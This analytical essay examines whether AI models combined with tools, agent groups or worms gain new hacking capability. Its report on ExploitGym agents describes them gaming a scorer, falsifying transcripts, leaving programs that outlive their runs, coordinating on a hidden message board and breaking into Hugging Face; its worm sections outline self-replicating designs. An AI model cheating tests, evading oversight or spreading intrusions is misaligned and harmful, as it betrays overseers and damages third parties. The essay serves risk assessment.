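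This seems to count against the objection, because it suggests that a good system around a weak model can replace a strong one. But the models did not have to pick the flawed function out of a large program, which is a big part of finding a flaw. People who already knew the answer had picked it for them. Fort showed the models that function, explained where its data came from, and in some tests added a hint about what to look for. The models also had no tools and ran no code. Fort acknowledges all this and calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

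The small models had much more difficulty with a second, subtler flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD. Only one recovered the full explanation, and another recovered most of it. One model that had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

After publication, a reader suggested giving the models the repaired FreeBSD function. In 13 of 19 runs, the models reported the flaw that had been fixed. At that rate, a program with 10,000 sound functions would produce almost 7,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be lower, since Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems and the repaired function closely resembled a flawed one. Still, a model that calls nearly every function flawed will also flag the ones that really are, so the perfect score on the original function is weaker evidence of skill than it seems.

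Fort argues that the false alarms make the surrounding system essential, because something has to filter them out. This is fair, but his experiment didn't include such a system. AISLE's record with real software is better evidence. Fort says its full system has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, where Mythos Preview had found one. However, the two searches weren't compared on equal budgets, and AISLE's system runs on a range of general models, including Anthropic's. Its success is a gain from scaffolding and expert design, and doesn't show how much a small model contributed.

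Fort also admits a limit to the small models' ability to exploit flaws. The exploit that Mythos Preview wrote for the FreeBSD flaw was too large to deliver at once, so the model sent it in 15 parts. None of the small models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them. Some suggested other solutions that looked plausible, but nobody tested them.

AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* makes a related claim about models trained as specialists. It cites CyberPal 2.0, a family of small security models from IBM, the largest of which came first at matching reported flaws to the right category of weakness. This helps defenders sort through many reports, but it has little to do with breaking into a network, so it doesn't show that a general model lacks anything an attacker needs.

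### What a skilled model still needs

Even if a general model is as good as any specialist at finding and exploiting flaws, it needs several things it can't supply by producing text.

A general model needs access to the target. In its tests, AISI gave the model access by placing it on the network, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks. An attacker using a commercial model would have to get past those safeguards, break into the network from outside and avoid its defenders. None of the three ranges measured whether the models could do that.

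The model needs software to carry out its decisions, and that software's speed and reliability matter. Incalmo depended on such programs, though none of them found a previously unknown flaw. Software is also needed for repetitive work. A fuzzer can try thousands of inputs in the time a large model takes to process one, and it has no per-token fee.

Results need checking as well. As Fort describes it, Anthropic's method for finding flaws with Mythos Preview runs the suspect program with a tool that detects when the program misuses its memory. If the model's idea is wrong, the tool detects nothing and the model can move on. Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good enough at writing exploits to test its own suspicions. But that test still requires running the program, and in Lohrasbi and colleagues' system, a second model that judged results by reading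 them was sometimes wrong.

Finally, long attacks need the memory that a scaffold provides. Luo and colleagues' scaffold kept the last three exchanges word for word and had the model summarise everything before them. The median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, far too many to fit in the model's context window at once.

Most of these parts are ordinary software that anyone can download or write, and the newest models can write some of it themselves. So they don't support the idea that a rare AI specialist is what's missing. But they do weaken the argument that the other parts add little because the model already has the skill.

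### When speed and cost become success

AISI's results for the two Astra models show that efficiency can differ greatly even when skill is the same. Both models succeeded every time on Zero Energy, but the median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. (*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports just over five hours for the newer model, presumably for one fast run.) The saving came from a better general model, so general models can acquire a specialist's cost advantage as well as its skill.

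On a defended network, a faster attack gives defenders less time to notice and stop it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of doing so in each hour. An attack lasting 15.4 hours would then go unnoticed about 45% of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. A specialist that halved the length of the shorter attack would raise the chance from 45% to 67%, even if it could do nothing the model can't. But if the faster attack were also twice as noticeable in each hour, which is plausible for a program that bombards a server with inputs, the gain would disappear.

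The objection most weakens the claim that the combination has a new capability in the strongest of the four senses, that it can do a kind of task that no part can do alone. A model that gets into Zero Energy with standard tools already does what the specialist in the hospital example was supposed to make possible. A flaw finder therefore no longer makes a new kind of attack possible on networks like these, at least for attackers who have such a model.

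If the danger threshold is taking over a small, undefended network in half of all attempts, the claim that a specialist pushes general models past it fails, because the newer Mythos Preview already succeeds in 6 out of 10. AISI has not yet measured how the models perform against networks that people are actively defending, and a specialist that saves time could still take them past a threshold there.

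The objection weakens the more modest claims less. A combination can still outperform its best component on any target where the general model sometimes fails, which includes most of Irregular's scenarios. The objection barely weakens the claim that a combination can outperform the general model alone on an equal budget. If a fuzzer does one stage for a hundredth of what the model would cost, then at some budgets the pair can finish the attack and the model alone can't. None of the experiments here compared a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with the same model plus a specialist on an equal budget.

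The objection also depends on which model the attacker has. Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, because AISI has found that open-weight models lag the best models by four to six months. Until then, attackers who can't get past the safeguards on commercial models have to use weaker models, and a specialist may supply a skill that those models lack. The attackers would still need a model good enough to direct the specialist. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, every model had the same library of exploits, and the weakest still failed on almost nine servers out of ten.

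## Groups of agents that pool what they find

A specialist is worth adding only if it is better, faster or cheaper at something than the general model. Copies of one model all have the same abilities, but a group of them might still do something that one copy can't. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to test separately began exchanging messages. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

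### Numbers, sharing and division of labour

The simplest advantage of a group is that it makes more attempts. If one agent succeeds in 10% of attempts, then among a hundred agents working separately, at least one will almost certainly succeed. A tester can measure this gain by running isolated copies and counting how often at least one succeeds. The gain disappears when a single agent is given the same total number of attempts.

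Sharing means that an agent can use what another agent has found. To measure its effect, a tester would run two groups with the same number of copies, the same tasks and the same token budget, and let only one group exchange messages.

Agents divide labour when they work on different parts of a job. Copies start with the same skills, but an agent that has spent a day on one server has notes about it that the others don't. Each agent also has to fit only its own part of the job into its limited input. A tester can compare a group that splits the job with one in which every agent attempts all of it. Time matters as well as token use, because ten agents that split a job may finish in a tenth of the time without saving any tokens.

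How much sharing adds depends on how many separate discoveries a task needs. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of making any given discovery, and all these chances are independent.

| Discoveries needed | One agent | 100 isolated agents | 100 agents that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | over 99.9% |

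When a task needs only one discovery, sharing doesn't help, because the agent that makes the discovery has already finished the task. When a task needs three, isolated agents usually fail because no single agent makes all three, while agents that share almost always succeed as a group. Both groups use the same number of tokens, apart from those used to write and read messages.

However, one agent with a hundred times the budget would do as well as the sharing group if it kept good notes, since it could combine its own discoveries, though it would take a hundred times as long. Pooling can therefore look like a new ability when the group is compared with isolated agents, even if it only saves time compared with one long-running agent.

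### Two claims about group-level capability

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which describes the three hypothetical chemistry systems, also claims more generally that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. Some limits, such as a narrow field of application or a lack of long-term planning and memory, make individual systems safer, but a group may overcome them. For example, agents that each lose everything when their run ends might still pursue a project for weeks if each one passes its notes to the next.

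*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls discussion of group-level effects "necessarily quite speculative", because they are hard to identify even in theory. It draws its lessons from simpler AI systems and from biology, and adds that AI agents may form effective groups more easily than living things do, since they can copy themselves and share information with little effort.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this "patchwork AGI", and use AGI to mean a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform.

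Tomašev and colleagues make a partly economic argument. A leading model costs too much for most tasks, so companies buy cheaper, specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Common standards for communication let agents find and hire one another. The network's abilities could then grow slowly as agents join, or suddenly when someone adds a better orchestrator. The researchers worry that nobody would recognise the change, because companies test their agents one at a time.

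Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that can produce a financial analysis, although no member can do so alone. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse trends. An orchestrator assigns the work and writes the summary.

The example doesn't support much of the claim, because the agents lack only each other's tools, and a single general model with the same search, document and coding tools could presumably write the report too. The economic argument has a similar weakness. A company that pays ten cheap agents to do a job that a leading model could also do saves money but creates no new capability. Tomašev and colleagues also cite agents' difficulty with long tasks, putting the limit for most models at under three hours of software work. Since then, Mythos Preview has completed a simulated attack that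 AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, so a network now has less to add on long tasks.

Tomašev and colleagues propose testing for a patchwork AGI by checking whether a group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups complete and look for clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information over a long time. But someone would still have to establish what each member could do alone, and with how large a budget. Tomašev and colleagues say their framework is about large future networks, not existing ones.

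### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July intrusion is much more concrete evidence, since agents pooled their findings and broke into a real company. OpenAI describes it in a technical report. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact parts of their report, but they write that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

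OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. The company wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability in order to design suitable safeguards, so it had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work. Each agent received a program with a flaw and had to exploit it to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets that let them work for days.

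About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Some tasks were impossible because the flaw in the program couldn't give an attacker the flag. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in a software store the agents shared. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages on this improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

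Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags calculated this way. The group spent most of the next few days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not using.

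An agent with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and began to organise the work. METR estimates that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents built easier versions of the programs they had to attack, to swap for the real ones. Others tried to falsify their own transcripts or to learn how the scorer worked.

Some agents also took risks for the benefit of the group. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't observe its own scoring. Several agents near the end of their budgets therefore left small programs to message the board when the scorer started. One of these programs revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. In other experiments, agents gave up their chance of completing their task, sometimes after others had pressed them to.

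During this period, agents also got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to an account) that people had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a flaw that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private files. A second agent reproduced the attack and shared its version, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. About eleven hours after the first discovery, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server and became one of the attack's coordinators. Agents then took on separate "lanes" of the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been using the board, more than 90% took part.

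The agents ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure. They gained that access less than 13 hours after running their first command on one of the units. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI recognised its probable involvement a week later.

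METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to learn how the scorer worked than to steal answers. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR used AI agents to classify these motives and didn't check the results in detail. OpenAI places more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions online. In both accounts, the agents attacked because they were trying to pass a test by cheating, and METR found that they knew the attack was outside their assigned task.

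### How much the exchange of findings helped

The clearest evidence of pooling is that agents used exploits and credentials that others had found. OpenAI reports that agents in separate evaluations reproduced the first attack on Hugging Face's servers. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the later exploit and ran commands on a different unit, and another used a credential from the board to read protected data. On 19 July, agents built on a third model also found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system.

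This shows that agents can pass findings to each other, even between models, but not that the attack depended on the exchange. One agent found both the credentials and the first flaw, and with more time it might have gone on to run commands without help. That step took eleven hours, and hundreds of agents worked on it for part of that time. A lone agent might have needed days or been just as quick.

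METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. It adds in a footnote that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge without more experiments, and that it is unclear how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The experiments on the scorer are the best candidates for something a lone agent couldn't do at all, because they needed one agent to end its run and another to read the result. But they gave the group only a little information, and no agent found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

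To measure what pooling added, OpenAI would have needed a similar group of agents with the same tasks and budgets but no message board. The thousands of agents that never found the board aren't a fair substitute, because the agents on the board would probably have behaved differently from them even without it. METR notes that agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents would probably not have discovered the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. METR's analysis covers only agents that used the board, so it doesn't provide the comparison either.

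The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of them, and it warns that the agents' summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was. OpenAI had also trained the models to collaborate, and models without that training might pool their findings less readily. But the behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson cites an AISI report that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

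### Anthropic's comparison of coordinated and independent agents

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum and received the same instructions to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. The comparison group used the usual method, in which each agent searches an assigned part of the code without contact with the others.

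| | Coordinated agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 266 | 21 |
| Found per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Found per million tokens, core code only | about 5 | 3.2 |

The coordinated agents found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code, and roughly half of the coordinated agents' finds were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability.

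The figure of about 5 in the table is half of the coordinated agents' 266 finds divided by all of their tokens. By this measure they still did better than the independent agents, even though including the tokens they spent searching elsewhere lowers their rate. But the independent agents made only 21 finds, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about two to five per million tokens. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit from coordination or a fairly large one.

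The groups also differed in more than coordination, because only the coordinated agents could choose where to search. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found easier flaws too. Or they might all have searched the same places, in which case the forum would have been useful for spreading agents out. Repeating the experiment with both groups free to search anywhere, and with equal tokens, would help settle this.

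The coordinated agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Anthropic regards the methods as complementary. The coordinated agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that groups like this will eventually outperform uncoordinated search.

### Why a live attack may gain more

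Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, accepts that the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token but argues that attacks on live systems gain more from coordination. If a vulnerability sits in one piece of code, an agent can find it alone by reading that piece. In a real attack, agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond. They can also combine findings. For instance, one agent can ask another to check its part of the system for a particular kind of flaw.

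The argument about combining findings fits the worked example. Searching code for flaws consists mostly of tasks that each need one discovery, so sharing adds little. The Hugging Face attack needed several discoveries in sequence, including a credential, a way to read private files and a way to run commands. In a task like this, an isolated agent is likely to lack something that another agent already has.

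The argument about speed is less certain, because large groups are also noisy. On 4 July, before the intrusion, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run sent so much traffic to the shared software store that it stopped working. This set off an investigation, and OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the store, which erased the agents' messages. But incident responders hadn't yet understood why the message board mattered, and a new one appeared within days. The extra alarms could cancel out the time saved, as with a fast but noisy specialist.

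Anderson doesn't offer measurements for either argument. Testers could collect them on Zero Energy or a similar cyber range by running isolated agents, agents with a message board, and one long-running agent against the same defended network with the same number of tokens.

### When groups do worse

Coordination uses tokens and time, and it can make the results worse. Without a planner, Zhu and colleagues' team of specialists did worse than a single agent. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that together pointed to the right one.

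Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the models could solve the problem. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or because the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

This seems at odds with how quickly exploits spread among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The difference may be that an agent can find out at once whether a credential or an exploit works by trying it, but someone has to argue for a fact about a job candidate. The agents on the message board also did worse with beliefs that were harder to test. They kept working to defeat a check that didn't exist, although one agent could have discovered the mistake by submitting a calculated flag and arranging for the result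 to reach the others.

Larger groups are also less efficient when agents depend on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based game together. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' changes made it into the finished program. The share fell most steeply for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. Every group's game was poor. Anthropic doesn't report how a single agent did, so the results show that efficiency fell as groups grew, but not that one agent would have done better.

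Copies of the same model also tend to produce the same ideas. When 30 agents started work on the game at once, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a test where agents had to share a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. This weakens the worked example's assumption that a hundred agents make a hundred independent searches. If they made only ten different searches between them, the sharing group's chance of making all three discoveries would fall from near certainty to about 28%.

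The agents on the message board had similar problems. METR reports that they overwrote each other's files and acted on confident but wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. They developed rules for holding or vetoing an action, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

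False information is especially dangerous to agents that pool what they find. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Network defenders might be able to exploit this weakness by planting false credentials or misleading files for agents to find and share. Agents can easily test a credential, but trying a planted one could reveal the attack.

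## Worms that carry or call on an AI model

The agents that broke into Hugging Face depended on models running on OpenAI's computers, so one company could stop them once it understood what they were doing. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without help from a user. Its copies run on the victims' computers, so no single company controls them all. In 2026 researchers built a worm that used a language model to decide how to get into each new machine, and they designed it to run that model on computers it had already taken over.

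### Fast copying with fixed methods

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread by exploiting flaws in common network software and guessing passwords. It reached about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time, though both figures were rough guesses. The worm destroyed no files, but a design mistake let it infect the same machine repeatedly, until the machine was running too many copies to do anything else.

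Slammer, in January 2003, was much faster. It was 376 bytes long and exploited one flaw in Microsoft's database software, for which Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes Slammer had reached most of the roughly 75,000 machines it eventually infected. It did nothing except copy itself, but the traffic this created put cash machines out of service and disrupted flights.

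The two big worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, were designed to do damage. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage. Both used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed months before. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, conclude from this history that patching has been enough to stop worms, because each one carries a fixed set of exploits. NotPetya is a partial exception, since it also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to spread to neighbouring ones, including machines with the patch. But it could still use only the methods its programmers had given it.

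Mirai, which took over home routers and cameras in 2016, had a similar limit. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote a study of it, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already worked on many kinds of device. But a person had to at least recompile the program for each new type of chip.

As a worm spreads, a language model could examine each machine, guess at its weakness, try a suitable attack and switch to another if it fails. This would combine a specialist program that copies the worm with a general model that decides how to attack.

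### The reproduction number

Whether a worm spreads or dies out depends on its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new machines that one infected machine goes on to infect. In its simplest form,

*R* = machines tried per day × success rate × days before removal

Suppose each copy of a hypothetical worm tries 10 machines a day, gets into 5% of them, and works for 4 days before someone removes it. Then *R* = 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2. Each generation is twice as large as the one before, so a single infected machine leads to 1,024 infected machines in the tenth generation.

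If defenders remove every copy after one day, *R* falls to 0.5, even though the worm is just as capable as before. A hundred infected machines would then infect 50 more, those 50 would infect 25, and the worm would die out after infecting about 200 machines in all.

Letting a model choose the method raises the success rate, but running the model takes time, so the worm tries fewer machines and may infect fewer overall. A simple worm that tries a million addresses a day and gets into one in 100,000 infects ten machines a day, whereas the worm in the example infects one every two days. As long as many machines share an unpatched flaw, a simple worm with a fixed method will usually spread faster.

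The model becomes useful when the vulnerable machines have different weaknesses. Suppose the vulnerable 5% is split evenly among five weaknesses, each present on a different 1% of machines. At the same pace, a worm that can exploit only one weakness has an *R* of 0.4 and dies out, while a worm that can exploit all five has an *R* of 2. Fixing one weakness everywhere reduces this to 1.6, so the worm still spreads. Defenders have to fix three to bring *R* below 1.

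The formula assumes that the worm never runs out of new targets. On a closed network, a worm with an *R* of 2 stops growing once it has infected half of the vulnerable machines, because half of the attempts that would have succeeded then reach machines that are already infected. The formula also leaves out how long a generation takes, which was well under a minute for Slammer at its fastest and could be days for a worm that has to run a language model.

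### An adaptive worm on 33 machines

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, released their worm in an isolated network in the first half of 2026. The worm used an open-weight language model from 2025, which they did not name or retrain. The model fits on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The worm is designed to install a copy of the model on every machine it takes over that has a suitable graphics processor. Infected machines without one send their requests to those that have one. If one of these processors becomes unavailable, the requests go to another, so there is no central server for defenders to shut down.

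Models of this size hack poorly on their own. They lose track of passwords they have found, repeat methods that have already failed and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues found that a model given only instructions and free use of tools failed quickly, so they built an elaborate scaffold. It divides the attack into phases, and ordinary software checks that the model has finished one phase before it can start the next. Within a phase, separate calls to the model propose a plan, criticise it, choose an action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is progressing. After several failures in a row, the scaffold makes the model try another idea. Prepared tools handle the detailed steps of installing the worm on a new machine, and a library supplies guidance on particular weaknesses. The copies also share the passwords they find, much as the agents on OpenAI's message board did.

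The network had 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows machines and smart devices. The researchers gave each machine at least one weakness. Some were published flaws, including the one WannaCry used, and others were mistakes such as a default password. They ran the experiment 15 times. Each run started from one infected machine and lasted seven days without human help.

| Stage reached | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
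|---|---|---|
| Correct weakness identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Elevated access gained | 23.1 | 70% |
| New copy of the worm running | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but they got that figure by dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses identified. As a share of all 33 machines, it is 70%. The worm copied itself through about five generations in a typical run and seven at most. Because it sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure, the researchers checked the machines directly for signs of infection as well as using its logs.

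Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model picked a suitable method but got the code or commands wrong. In another quarter, it recognised the type of weakness but couldn't find where it was. Lohrasbi and colleagues' judges also often blamed faulty commands when an expert supplied the plan. The worm partly made up for these mistakes by trying again, often from a different copy of itself. But if every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, four attempts per machine would have been enough for 90% of the machines. After a week, the worm had not gained elevated access to almost a third of them, which suggests that some machines were much harder for it than the average success rate implies.

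The researchers also tested three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It didn't discover these flaws, and for two of them its library contained public instructions for exploiting them. But it could use those instructions without a programmer adding the new exploit, as a traditional worm would have required. Both 2017 worms succeeded months after a fix was available, so a worm that can use new flaws within days could be a serious problem for organisations that patch slowly.

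### What the model contributed

The worm did about as well without standard attack software as with it, so ready-made exploits don't seem to explain its success. The prepared installation tools mattered more. Without them, the model kept making errors when it tried to set up a new copy, and with them it succeeded on 88% of the machines it had exploited. Incalmo's results showed a similar pattern, in which a model chose what to do and ordinary programs did the parts the model got wrong.

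The experiment didn't include a worm with the same tools and library but no model, which would try every method in a fixed order. Guan and colleagues argue that building one would take a lot of engineering, and that it would struggle with weaknesses that differ from machine to machine, such as a badly configured website. That is plausible. Averaged across machines, the AI worm exploited mistakes of this kind in 55% of attempts, about the same as the 52% for published flaws. But a scripted worm might do just as well on the published flaws, one of which was exploited by WannaCry, itself a scripted worm. The model therefore probably added an ability to exploit the more varied weaknesses, but the experiment doesn't measure how much better the combination did than its best single part.

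### The missing defenders and the borrowed processors

Every machine on the test network had an exploitable weakness, and none had antivirus or monitoring software. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions made the worm look more successful than it would be on a real network, where many machines would have no usable weakness and someone would eventually remove the copies. They also chose not to give the worm ways to hide, so a malicious version might be harder to detect.

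The experiment can't provide a reproduction number because nobody removed any copies. Averaging how many machines each infected machine went on to infect doesn't help, because every infected machine except the first was infected by exactly one other, so the average in a finished run is always just below 1. The number of copies rose steadily at first and then slowed, whereas a worm with plenty of targets should have spread faster and faster. With only 33 machines, the copies may have started running out of easy targets almost at once, so it is hard to say how the worm would grow on a network of thousands.

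The graphics processors are another limitation of the experiment. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have one, and in the main runs even those five didn't run the model. The researchers had 30 processors for all their experiments, so the worm's queries went to a shared pool outside the simulated network. In a separate test, the worm managed to install the model on a captured machine with a real graphics processor in about 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers admit that the worm may have spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single processor.

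The paper's claim that the worm sustains itself on stolen computing power combines results from two experiments. In one, the worm spread for a week using borrowed processors, and in the other it set up a model on a captured processor. The combination seems likely to work, but in none of the published runs did the worm spread for a week using only processors it had captured.

### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

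It is easier to deny hardware to a worm that needs expensive graphics processors than to one that runs on household gadgets. Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated the second kind for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published on 12 October. They concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

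In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get inference (running a trained model to produce output) working on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from Macs to Google's specialised AI chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next. So a worm of this kind might get better at handling a type of device as it spreads, without anyone retraining the model.

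Another experiment split the model Gemma4-26B-A4B across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, because it was too large for any one box. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

The researchers tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, each with a control port deliberately left open without a password. GLM-5.2, a very large open-weight model, had to move from device to device and set up a working model on each. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. They could ask a larger model for help, but didn't use that option well.

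| Experiment | Model | Result | What the experiment left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Ran on 8 of 9 types | Spreading to other machines |
| Television boxes | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens per second on 15 boxes | Spreading to other machines |
| Simulated devices | GLM-5.2 | All 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | A real break-in, and copying GLM-5.2 itself |

These results don't yet show a self-sufficient worm. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size, on each device. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread, because the small models could not direct the next step.

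Zhou and Freeman report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps separately but make mistakes when doing all of them in sequence. Completing the sequence reliably therefore takes a model too large for the devices. According to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*, Anthropic stressed that it had not shown a fully autonomous system spreading across real household devices.

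Better scaffolding might close some of the gap. The model in the Toronto worm fitted on one graphics processor and could still break in, install a copy and move on, using prepared tools for the part it was worst at. But that processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, and none of the television boxes had more than 4 gigabytes.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They base this on a general index of AI ability, which may not closely track performance on such a specific task. Matching GLM-5.2 would also only mean succeeding on devices with an open port. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have said the time to worry seriously was around the summer of 2027. He added that Anthropic's staff may know things about frontier research that he doesn't.

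### How slowly such a worm would spread

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic estimated that setting up inference on a new device at the speed of the television boxes would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. A conventional worm can set itself up on a new device in seconds.

These times limit the reproduction number. Suppose a copy survives for four days, works on one device at a time and never fails. At 28 hours per device, it could set up at most three new copies before its removal. At 71 hours it could set up only one, so the worm could replace itself but not multiply. At 150 hours it would be removed before it finished the first. Failures and the time needed to find and break into suitable devices would further reduce the number of new copies.

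Tom's Hardware also calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each. The total is right, but it makes the worm look slower than it would be because the copies work at the same time. If every copy produced another every 28 hours, and none failed or was removed, the worm would reach two million devices in 21 doublings, or about 25 days. Slow copying therefore protects people only if someone finds and cleans the infected devices in the meantime, and many owners of cheap television boxes would never notice anything wrong.

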